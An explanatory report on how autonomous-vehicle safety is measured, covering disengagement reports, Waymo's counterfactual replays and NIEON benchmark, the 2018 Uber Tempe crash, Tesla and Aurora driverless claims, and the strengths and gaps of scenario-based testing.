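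Companies may not all have been counting the same thing. Schwall and colleagues use "disengagement" for every switch out of automated mode and describe California's definition as narrower, covering only certain safety-relevant cases. Yet the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, written for the rules that replaced the reports, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The two definitions could produce very different counts. Waymo's Phoenix data for 2019 imply more than 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 225 miles, whereas the California rate was about one every 10,000 miles. The cities differ, but the definition probably accounts for most of that gap.

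Even when companies define disengagements the same way, the rate depends heavily on the drivers and their instructions. A company that tells its drivers to step in at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, although waiting makes the test more dangerous. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that the rate may fall because drivers have come to trust the car, even if the system hasn't changed. The rate also falls when drivers aren't paying attention.

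Disengagement counts also depend on software settings, because the ADS itself sometimes asks the human to take over. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors' Are Accompanied by Cars*, reports that Tesla's Full Self-Driving now keeps trying to recover after certain errors that used to trigger an immediate handover. This reduces disengagements, and it may be a real improvement, since a driverless car has to recover by itself. But the lower count doesn't measure how risky the recoveries were.

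Companies also choose where they test. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that the disengagement rate depends on test conditions as well as the system's behaviour, so a company testing on quiet suburban streets can report a lower rate than one testing a better system in a crowded city centre. The disengagement reports left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao and colleagues call treating the rate as a safety indicator wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it gives companies a reason to improve the rate instead of the car.

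*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites research that found the written descriptions of disengagements repetitive and often too thin to reconstruct what had happened. It also cites a survey in which disengagements started by the system fell as companies gained experience, while those started by drivers stayed high. The survey attributes this to drivers' lack of trust, but they might equally have been seeing errors that the system did not detect. The counts cannot show which explanation is right.

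### What California collects now

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the last annual release under the old rules, covered more than 9 million test miles and warned that disengagement reports were not designed for comparing companies. The DMV dropped disengagement reporting in the new rules adopted on 28 April 2026 because, it said, the reports had not provided meaningful safety insights.

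Companies must instead report system failures, in which a malfunction or degradation stops the ADS from driving reliably and the test driver has to take over. They must also report miles driven, crashes, and immobilisations of driverless vehicles. Another new measure is hard braking during tests. Under the DMV's February proposal, an event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second (7 mph), on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

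Hard braking is a better measure in one respect, because it has a physical threshold and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of why the driver intervened. The system-failure category is less satisfactory, because if software with no apparent fault misjudges a cyclist and the safety driver steps in, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The industry asked for this measure to avoid reporting routine takeovers. But some precautionary takeovers reveal poor judgement by the software, and the public may now hear less about those.

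The new rules also set a minimum amount of testing. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. It must drive 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case. Fifty thousand miles is weak statistical evidence. At the human crash rate reported by Teoh and colleagues, a driver would have an 82% chance of covering that distance without a police-recorded crash, and a car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance.

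### Replaying each takeover

A developer with full logs can do better than count disengagements by simulating what the car would have done had the human not intervened. Schwall and colleagues did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019. They also included 65,000 driverless miles from 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

The replay started with the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Waymo fed these and the sensor recordings to the software version that had been driving, and simulated the car's path over the next few seconds. It then checked whether that path overlapped with anyone else's recorded position. If it did not, the takeover had not prevented any contact.

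An overlap doesn't always mean there would have been a crash, because other people might have reacted differently. In an example from Schwall and colleagues, a Waymo slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the safety driver sees that the pedestrian won't cross, takes over and keeps going. In the replay, the Waymo continues to slow, and the car behind drives through it because it follows its recorded path, on which it never braked. Waymo therefore replaced the other driver's recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve after a certain reaction time. If the vehicles still touched, Waymo estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

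Fewer than 0.1% of disengagements led to simulated contact. The table gives the results for these, along with the contacts that actually happened.

| Contacts | Actual | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| With at least a 10% chance of an injury, however minor | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| With an airbag deployed or expected to deploy | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Angled, with one vehicle crossing or turning | 1 | 14 | 15 |

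The cars had actually touched something 20 times. Schwall and colleagues counted two of those events as simulated because the replay showed that they would have been worse without the safety driver. By this estimate, removing the safety driver would have raised the number of contacts from 20 to 47, a factor of 2.4. That is far below the factor of 100 in the earlier example, mainly because so many of the actual contacts were cars hitting a Waymo from behind, which the safety driver could do little to prevent. The safety driver made much more difference in angled collisions. In 11 of the 15 angled collisions, the other vehicle had failed to give way, and in the other four it had tried to pass on the right while the Waymo was turning right.

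These results depend on what Waymo assumed about other road users. Its model gave a single response to each situation, but real people vary in how quickly they react and whether they are looking. A driver who reacts half a second later than the model could turn a simulated near miss into a collision. Waymo calibrated the model on human crashes and near-crashes, but the model is proprietary, so outsiders could not check it. In one case, Waymo judged that a wrong-way driver was probably impaired or very tired, so it made the pessimistic assumption that the driver would do nothing to avoid the stationary Waymo car. In the replay, the driver hits it at 29 mph.

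Schwall and colleagues describe such replays as informative but not definitive. They are more realistic than invented scenarios because everything up to the takeover really happened, but they cover only a few seconds, so they cannot show whether a car that avoided a collision would later have got stuck. They also rely on an attentive safety driver, because each replay starts from a takeover. An error that the driver missed and that happened to do no harm is not counted.

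### Attention falls as errors become rare

A car that averages 25 mph and makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles drives for 400 hours between errors. The safety driver has to watch all that time and then react within seconds. The NTSB reviewed research on aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring, and concluded that people are very poor at this task. They detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, a problem researchers call automation complacency.

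The catch rate c may therefore fall as the software improves. If errors become ten times rarer but the safety driver catches 90% of them instead of 99%, the supervised car still crashes once in a million miles, even though the software would be ten times safer on its own.

The Tempe crash is an extreme case. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's ADS detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never predicted her path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators often met such pedestrians.

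The ADS detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to act. After that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the ADS was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar and the ADS's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

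The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, but it also blamed Uber's weak supervision. Five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from its cars and given the remaining operator both jobs. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. The few they watched showed 18 operators using phones in less than a year. The operator in the crash had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had no disciplinary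 record. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

### Supervised consumer cars are not evidence for robotaxis

Tesla has far more supervised miles than any test fleet, because its customers drive with Full Self-Driving every day. Even if the factor of seven in its October report is correct, it compares human drivers with a car whose owner is ready to take over. If owners prevent 86% of the crashes the software would otherwise cause, the software alone would be no safer than the human drivers in the comparison. If they prevent 99%, it would crash about 14 times as often as those drivers.

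There is no simple way to correct for this, because the share of the system's mistakes that owners catch is unknown and probably varies from one owner to another. Owners can also switch the system on for an easy freeway and drive themselves through roadworks or a storm, whereas a robotaxi has to handle whatever is on its route. The crash rate also depends on whether the company counts crashes that happen just after an owner takes over.

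A drive without interventions is better evidence than a supervised crash rate, because nobody had to correct the software, but a single drive proves little. Hurd reports that a Tesla crossed the United States from Los Angeles to New York without an intervention. By the 3/m rule, those roughly 2,800 miles show only that interventions probably happen less than once every 930 miles. Even that estimate may be too optimistic, because people are more likely to publicise a successful attempt than a failed one.

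### Taking the person out

Companies usually remove the human in stages, which outsiders can find hard to tell apart. On 22 January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Tesla had begun robotaxi drives in Austin with no safety monitor in the car. This was literally true, but a passenger's video showed other cars following the robotaxi, and Hurd concluded that the monitors had moved into them. SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* was more cautious, noting that Tesla had not explained what those cars were for. Tesla counts driverless miles from the same day, so a human may have been following close behind for some of the first ones. Someone in a following car would be less able to prevent a sudden collision than someone at the wheel, but might be able to help a stuck car.

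By August, most of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin seem to have been running without a monitor on board. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) cites a crowdsourced tracker that had logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor. Volunteers, not Tesla, supplied these figures, and rides that nobody logged may have had monitors.

Aurora made its first driverless truck run between Dallas and Houston on 27 April 2025, after months of supervised freight runs. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, rode in the back. Land Line's *Aurora to put human back in driver's seat* reports that the service initially had two trucks, which did not drive at night or in even light rain. On 16 May, after some 6,000 driverless miles, Urmson announced that an observer would sit in the driver's seat. Paccar, which built the trucks, had asked for the observer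 because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora maintained that its safety case showed no need for one.

Aurora says the observers did not drive or supervise, so it continued to count the miles as driverless. That is fair if the observers would not have touched the controls even in an emergency, because they then had no effect on the crash record. But an observer who would grab the wheel to avoid a crash is in practice a safety driver, and the miles should count as supervised. Land Line asked whether the observers could take control, and Aurora did not immediately answer.

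The question affects most of Aurora's record, which stood at nearly 440,000 driverless miles at the end of June 2026. The company did not launch its second generation of trucks, built by International, with nobody behind the wheel until 22 July. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora completed its safety case for these trucks before the launch and that an employee may still ride in the rear seat to give feedback or roadside help. At that time Paccar and Volvo had not fully approved operation without an observer, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited in FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that Aurora said in October that it expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

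## How scenario-based tests are built and scored

Safety drivers meet dangerous situations only by chance, and may wait months to see the same one again. In a scenario-based test, engineers create the situation on a closed track or in a simulator, run it, change one detail, and run it again. They learn how the ADS handles the situations they chose, but to estimate its crash rate they would also need to know how often each situation occurs on the road.

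### From a sentence to a test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) describes proving the safety of highly automated vehicles by distance driven alone as too expensive. It proposes describing each test situation at three levels of detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the UN's vehicle experts have since adopted the paper's terminology.

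A functional scenario describes a traffic situation in words. For example, on a straight freeway, a car in the next lane cuts in ahead of the automated vehicle and may then brake. The words come from an agreed vocabulary so that experts understand one another, and replacing "car" with "truck" or "straight" with "curved" gives a new scenario.

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. It may also give the range a probability distribution, since some values are much more common than others. Parameters can also depend on one another. Menzel and colleagues mention lane width, which varies with curve radius. In a cut-in, drivers probably leave more room at higher speeds, so a designer who ignored this would produce many combinations of speed and gap that rarely occur in traffic.

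A concrete scenario fixes every value. The table gives invented figures for the cut-in.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated vehicle | 20–30 m/s | 25 m/s (56 mph) |
| Speed of the other car | 10–30 m/s | 15 m/s (34 mph) |
| Gap when the other car starts to move over | 5–80 m | 35 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–6 s | 3 s |
| Braking by the other car after it crosses the line | 0–6 m/s² | none |

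The other car crosses the lane line halfway through its manoeuvre, after 1.5 seconds. The automated vehicle is 10 m/s faster, so by then the gap has shrunk from 35 metres to 20. Engineers turn this into a test case by adding the equipment for the run and the behaviour they expect, which here is that the vehicles don't touch.

Test designers also have to decide when a scenario starts. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) reports that the UN regulation on automated lane keeping starts the scenario when the lane change begins, while some researchers start it five seconds before the other car moves sideways. In the example, the gap at that earlier moment was 85 metres. A cautious driver might already have slowed down for the slower car in the next lane, but a test that starts at a gap of 35 metres does not account for that.

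The three levels are associated with PEGASUS, a research project on automated motorway driving funded by Germany's economics ministry. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) summarises the project's method in five steps. Developers derive logical scenarios from expert knowledge and traffic data, set requirements and criteria for each, store them in a database, assess the system against them, and compare the evidence with the safety claims they want to make. The database sorts each scenario's contents into six layers, from the road through roadworks, moving objects and weather to digital information. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the aim as breaking a vast, continuous test space into a manageable number of logical scenarios.

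ISO 34502, a standard published in 2022, sets out a similar process for the whole industry. However, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, it covers only limited-access highways. Robotaxis spend most of their time on city streets, which have far more kinds of manoeuvre and interaction, so their developers have had to extend the method themselves.

### Where the scenarios come from

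*A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) distinguishes two ways of deriving scenarios. Experts can write them from the vehicle's specification, standards and accident data, or analysts can extract them from recorded traffic. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) took the second approach and extracted concrete scenarios from recorded driving on German motorways.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo built a set of test scenarios for its driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The scenarios cover the "responder role", in which another road user does something surprising and the Waymo vehicle has to react. Engineers first combined types of road user, starting and ending positions, traffic controls, road features and manoeuvres. They then removed combinations that could not produce a conflict, such as two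 vehicles approaching from opposite directions and both turning right. They kept the rest and added complications such as steep hills, low sun and objects that block the view.

Waymo next checked the list against crash data. Federal databases cover the whole country, but they miss many minor crashes and rely on police reports and later investigations, which seldom record exactly how the vehicles moved beforehand. Waymo therefore also used studies that had put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars, dashcam footage, and recordings of the traffic around its own vehicles. These sources supply realistic speeds and accelerations. All of them describe conflicts that people caused, so they suit tests of the responder role but would be a poor guide to mistakes that only software makes.

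A new service area requires new scenarios. Waymo started with those it had used in suburban Chandler, Arizona, dropped the ones involving roundabouts, and added light-rail crossings. Its recordings showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Ten-second stretches with more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, and scooter riders or skateboarders passed close to the vehicle at speed 17 times as often in the new areas. Engineers therefore staged scenes in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

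Failures during supervised drives are the last source of scenarios. When Waymo's replay of a takeover ends in a collision, engineers check whether the test set contains a similar conflict. Of 419 such events with the Waymo vehicle in the responder role, 106 had no match, so engineers wrote new scenarios for them. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way that nobody had thought to include.

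### Choosing which values to run

A single logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. A grid is the simplest way to sample them. Testing ten values for each of the five cut-in parameters takes 100,000 runs, and adding road grip and lighting at ten values each raises the total to ten million. Engineers call this growth parameter explosion.

Menzel and colleagues cite several ways to reduce the number of runs. One is to group values that should produce the same result and test one from each group. Another is to concentrate on values at the edges of the ranges. Both depend on engineers judging which differences won't affect the result. Waymo reasons, for example, that when a vehicle pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it hardly matters whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. Kusano and colleagues say that testing every possible appearance of every object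 could make the set of tests hundreds or thousands of times larger, so Waymo tests object recognition separately.

With random sampling, a computer draws the values from the probability distributions in the logical scenario. If the distributions are right, the share of failures estimates how often the vehicle would fail in real cut-ins. But nearly all real cut-ins are harmless, so most runs reveal no failures unless the sampling favours rare, dangerous cases.

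A boundary search uses each result to choose the next run. Suppose the automated vehicle hits the other car when the gap at the lane line is 10 metres and misses it at 40. A run at 25 metres shows which half of the range contains the boundary, and after six such runs engineers know it to within half a metre. The search works if the vehicle fails below the boundary and succeeds everywhere above it. Software trained on examples might also fail in a small range of conditions above the boundary, say at 31 metres in low sun, and the search could easily miss that failure.

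Waymo prefers a fixed set of scenarios because it can then compare one software release with the next. To check that the set is useful, it runs a model of a human driver through the scenarios at several response times. If slower responses don't lead to significantly more collisions in some group of scenarios, the group is too easy, too hard or too small to reveal the difference between good and bad driving, and engineers add more scenarios.

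### How track, simulator, road and audit share the work

Different settings suit different tests. A working group under the UN's forum on vehicle regulations developed what it calls a "multi-pillar" method. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French transport ministry document, describes the method as combining audit, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. *Testing and type approval*, from the automotive standards association ASAM, also lists a scenario catalogue and the monitoring of vehicles in service.

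For the cut-in, a simulator could run thousands of combinations overnight. A track team could then stage a few dozen of them, with a soft target in place of the other car, to check whether the real vehicle behaves as the simulator predicted. Drives in traffic would add cut-ins by people who don't know they are part of a test, which would show whether the chosen ranges are realistic. Because test runs can't show how the company chose the ranges or what it did about failures, an auditor would examine both.

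Waymo's tests rely mostly on simulation, though much of the input is real. People act out a conflict on a closed track while an instrumented vehicle records it, and engineers replay the recording in simulation to test each new software release. They can change the other road users' positions or speeds to turn a conflict that was safe to stage into a simulated emergency. Scenes too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those at high speed or with a light-rail train, are entirely synthetic.

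Before each new driverless launch, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on a test track with the same software. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track and if, in most runs, the simulated vehicle is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, meaning it brakes no earlier. This is a sensible check because it tests whether the simulator makes the vehicle look safer than it is. Collisions on the track must not hurt anyone, so Waymo uses soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. Conflicts with other vehicles, including cut-ins, make up about half of the full test set, but this comparison does not cover them.

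UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, including a shared validation method. Under the global technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test virtually, on tracks and on real roads, operate a safety management system, write a safety case, and monitor vehicles after release. They must also show that their testing, including the simulation software, is credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A companion regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals was still pending in late 2026. Under the United Nations notice (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of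 30 July.

As drafted in March, the new rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers therefore seem to have considerable freedom to choose their own scenarios, provided they can defend the choice. Some authorities specify more. The European Union sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities use, and China told the UN's working party that its national rules would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions.

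### Measuring how close a run came to disaster

Engineers also measure criticality, or how close a situation came to a collision, because a score that records only whether the vehicles touched would treat a comfortable stop and a miss by a few centimetres as equal. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) names time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972, as the most widely used measure. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. In the example, it is 20 ÷ 10 = 2.0 seconds when the other car crosses the line.

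Time to collision is how long the vehicles would take to touch if neither changed speed. If another car crosses the lane line 20 metres ahead of the automated vehicle and is travelling 10 m/s slower, time to collision is 2.0 seconds. It is still 2.0 seconds if the other car is braking at 2 m/s², although the vehicles would then touch after 1.7 seconds. A modified version of the measure includes acceleration and gives the shorter figure. Another measure, time to brake, is how long the automated vehicle can wait before it has to start braking. If the other car holds its speed and the automated vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², the automated vehicle closes 10² ÷ (2 × 6) = 8.3 metres of the gap while slowing to the other car's speed, so it must start braking within about 1.2 seconds of the other car crossing the line.

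*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines post-encroachment time as the interval between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and another entering it. It is most useful where paths cross. If a cyclist clears a junction half a second before a car arrives, the post-encroachment time is half a second, which measures how narrowly they missed each other. In the cut-in, the patch could be the road beneath the other car as it crosses the line. If that car is 5 metres long, it clears the patch after 0.3 seconds, and an automated vehicle that hasn't yet braked arrives after 0.8 seconds. The post-encroachment time is then about half a second, even if the vehicles collide farther down the road.

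If a test ends in a collision, Waymo estimates how likely it is to cause a serious injury. It first calculates the severity of the impact from the speeds, masses and angle of impact. For example, if two cars of equal weight stay together after a rear-end collision at a closing speed of 8 m/s, each changes speed by 4 m/s. A statistical model built from real crashes then converts the severity into the probability of a serious injury, defined as level 3 or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the model uses the impact speed directly.

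Waymo counts a simulated collision as a serious injury event when the estimated probability of serious injury reaches 5% for collisions between vehicles, 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, or 1.5% for child pedestrians. Children have a lower threshold because the injury model doesn't allow for age, and a vehicle is more likely to strike a child with its lower front. A collision between vehicles with a 4.9% risk is left out of the injury count, just as a gentle tap is, although the separate count of collisions includes both.

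### A model driver as the pass mark

No driver can avoid every collision, so a test needs a standard for which ones the ADS should avoid. UN Regulation 157, of 2021, uses a reference driver model as its standard. The regulation covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, originally at speeds up to 60 km/h. As *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains, the system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "skilled and attentive human driver" would have avoided it. The regulation applies this standard to three types of scenario, including the cut-in.

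Suppose the model driver starts braking one second after the other car crosses the line and brakes at 6 m/s². These values are illustrative, not the regulation's. In that second, the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 10. Braking takes another 8.3 metres, so the model driver avoids the other car by 1.7 metres, and an ADS that hits the other car fails. If the other car also brakes at 2 m/s², the model driver hits it at a closing speed of 8.5 m/s (19 mph), and the collision counts as unpreventable. An ADS that started braking within 0.48 seconds could still avoid the collision, but it doesn't have to do so to pass.

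Repeating the calculation for other closing speeds, with no braking by the other car, gives the boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions.

| Closing speed | Smallest gap at the line that the model driver can handle | Time to collision at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7.1 m | 1.42 s |
| 10 m/s | 18.3 m | 1.83 s |
| 15 m/s | 33.8 m | 2.25 s |

A single limit on time to collision would be a poor test, as the last column shows. At 1.8 seconds, the model driver has time to spare at the lowest speed but is certain to crash at the highest.

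The boundary also depends on the choice of model driver. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes an alternative, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which represents a defensive driver who brakes gently and early to avoid braking hard later. Such a driver would prevent some cut-in collisions that a driver who waits for the other car to cross the line could not. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* found that the choice of parameters affects the results of the regulation's scenarios, and that how much depends on the scenario type, the driver model and the criterion. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same scheme and disagree about whether a vehicle is good enough. According to *The ConScenD Dataset*, the regulation describes its physical tests only at the functional level, and the technical service that carries out the approval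 tests chooses the values.

Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. Kusano and colleagues point out that no such person exists, because every driver looks away from the road at times.

NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent. The model's designers examined recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. For each conflict, they measured the ramp-up time, from the start of the surprising event to the point at which the surprise was complete. They then fitted a straight line:

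response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

In a cut-in, the ramp-up might begin when the other car first drifts towards the line and end when it is clearly moving into the lane. The model responds quickly to a sudden swerve, which has a short ramp-up, and later to a slow drift, which stays ambiguous for longer. People do the same, so this is more realistic than using one reaction time for every situation. Waymo then simulates braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and keeps the best result. This makes the standard harder to meet, because a real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome.

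The intercept sets the difficulty of the test. Lowering it makes the model respond sooner in every scenario, which is roughly like choosing a faster driver from the population. Because collisions with pedestrians and cyclists are more likely to be severe, Waymo uses a lower intercept for those conflicts than for conflicts with vehicles. The data came from passenger car drivers, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying the model to heavy trucks would need further analysis.

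### Waymo's fatal-crash reconstructions and collision tests

In 2021, before Waymo used NIEON as a pass mark, Scanlon and colleagues at the company reconstructed fatal collisions from the area around Chandler where its driverless cars operated. They ran Waymo's software in simulations of these crashes, using synthetic sensor data. A second study in 2022 put NIEON into reconstructed fatal crashes. According to Kusano and colleagues, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% in the responder role, which they cite as evidence that NIEON is a demanding benchmark.

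That figure is impressive, but the choice of crashes makes it hard to interpret. In every case the original driver's response had ended in a death, so almost any different response would probably have done less harm. An ordinary human driver given a second attempt at the same conflicts would probably also have prevented some of the risk. The reconstructions also provide little evidence about situations that people handle well but software might not, because those situations did not end in fatal crashes.

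The collision avoidance programme is broader. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described comparing the ADS with a simulated reference agent based on human driving data. By 2022, the evaluation for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% involving a pedestrian or cyclist and 52% another vehicle. Waymo divided them into 35 safety groups by the type of conflict and the other party. In each group, and for all vehicles and all pedestrians and cyclists taken together, the software had to have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON.

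The count leaves out collisions in which the Waymo is stationary or is hit only in the rear. Kusano and colleagues argue that NIEON would have fared the same in these cases, so leaving them out doesn't change the comparison. The tests also don't cover what might happen next, such as a third vehicle hitting the Waymo after it swerves into the next lane to avoid a car cutting in. Sensor failures are also excluded, and Waymo assesses them separately.

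The software passed on both measures. Kusano and colleagues don't report by how much, which matters because the simulator's results vary slightly between runs. When Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision score in a safety group usually varied by no more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios. The average group has about 370 scenarios, so 1.5% is five or six collisions. If the software passed in some group by only two or three collisions, another run might have reversed the result.

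### Objections to the pass mark

The developer decides how hard its own test is. In the cut-in example, the model driver missed the other car by 1.7 metres, and at a closing speed of 10 m/s each extra tenth of a second reduces that gap by one metre. A response two-tenths of a second slower would turn the miss into a collision, and an ADS that also collided would no longer fall short of the model. Kusano and colleagues reply that NIEON is based on data from real drivers, assumes a driver who never looks away, and uses the best of three manoeuvres. They add that Waymo keeps tightening its targets. These are good reasons to think the benchmark is fairly strict, but an outsider can't confirm it without the intercepts, which the paper does not give.

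A regulator could remove the conflict of interest by specifying the model itself, as Regulation 157 does for its three types of scenario. The 2026 rules require an ADS to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026). If they define the pass mark no more precisely than the March drafts did, manufacturers and authorities will have to decide case by case what "competent" means.

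Group totals can also hide individual failures. In a group of 370 scenarios, the ADS could hit 20 road users whom NIEON would have avoided, avoid 20 whom NIEON would have hit, and still pass. One of the 20 it hit might be a child in plain view. Waymo replies that nobody could build a system that beats NIEON in every variation, and that scoring 35 groups separately exposes weaknesses that a single total would hide. Scoring by group is a reasonable compromise for deciding whether a release has improved. It gives less reason to accept any particular collision that NIEON would have avoided, and someone still has to investigate why each one happened.

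The totals are also unweighted, so a common conflict, such as a car leaving a driveway, may count no more than one that occurs once in ten million miles. Kusano and colleagues state that the tests do not estimate a crash rate. An ADS could match NIEON in every group and still crash more often than a human driver if it got into conflicts more often.

That possibility leads to the more basic criticism that good drivers avoid many of these conflicts altogether. They hang back from a car drifting towards the line and slow down beside parked vans. A test that starts with the conflict under way measures only the last few seconds. Waymo answers that other people will keep causing emergencies however well its cars drive, and that it assesses the rest of their driving with other methods, including simulated replays of ordinary driving.

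One of its own results shows that the score alone can make software look worse when it may well have become more cautious. In a new release, the software braked earlier and harder for pedestrians crossing in front of it, where the previous version had braked lightly and passed close by. Simulated collisions in that safety group rose. NIEON's results also changed, because the new behaviour altered when NIEON began evasive action, and the increase relative to NIEON was one collision. Waymo's engineers examined the runs, judged the new behaviour more cautious, and made no further changes because the group still met the criteria.

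## Where scenario-based testing falls short

A perfect score on a scenario test shows that the vehicle handled the situations engineers thought of, at the parameter values they chose to test. How well the score predicts performance on the road depends on which situations and values they left out.

### Too many combinations to run

Testing every combination of eight parameters with ten values each takes 100 million runs for a single situation, such as a cut-in. If each run covers 20 seconds, that adds up to 63 years of driving. A company with 10,000 simulators running at real-time speed could finish in a little over two days. But adding two more parameters, also with ten values each, would extend that to most of a year, and the software would have changed several times by then.

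Since engineers can't run everything, they use coverage measures to say how much they have tried.

| Coverage measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Share of all parameter combinations run | Values between the grid points, and parameters nobody included |
| Combinatorial | Share of all pairs (or triples) of values that occur together in some run | Failures that need more values to coincide |
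| ODD | Share of the listed road types, weather and speeds that the tests include | How hard the tests were: one easy drive in rain counts as rain |
| Scenario type | Share of the situations in a catalogue or in recorded traffic that the tests include | Situations that the catalogue or recordings lack |
| Code | Share of the program's instructions, or of a neural network's units, that the tests activate | Whether the resulting behaviour was right |

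Combinatorial coverage saves the most work. Eight parameters with ten values each give 2,800 pairs of values. Each run covers 28 of them, so a carefully chosen set of 121 runs can cover them all. Covering every triple takes at most 1,331 runs. The approach works well if failures depend on only two or three values. If the vehicle fails only when a slow car, a short gap, a wet road and low sun coincide, the 121 runs cover at most 1.2% of the combinations of those four parameters.

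Random sampling is another way to deal with the large number of combinations. One night of computing is enough for 3,000 random runs. If none fails, the 3/m rule gives 95% confidence that the vehicle fails in less than 0.1% of the combinations, however many parameters there are. But 0.1% of 100 million combinations is 100,000, and the runs don't show whether those are freak cases or ordinary ones.

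### Situations that nobody listed

Coverage measures do not help with situations missing from the scenario list. ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, addresses hazards that occur even though no part has broken, for instance because the designers did not foresee how a sensor would respond to glare. It divides situations into four areas, shown here with invented examples.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
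| Known | Tests confirm that the car stops for a pedestrian at a crosswalk | Engineers know that low sun can hide a traffic light from the cameras |
| Unknown | The car would cope with a parade float, though nobody has tried one | The car would misjudge something that nobody has thought of |

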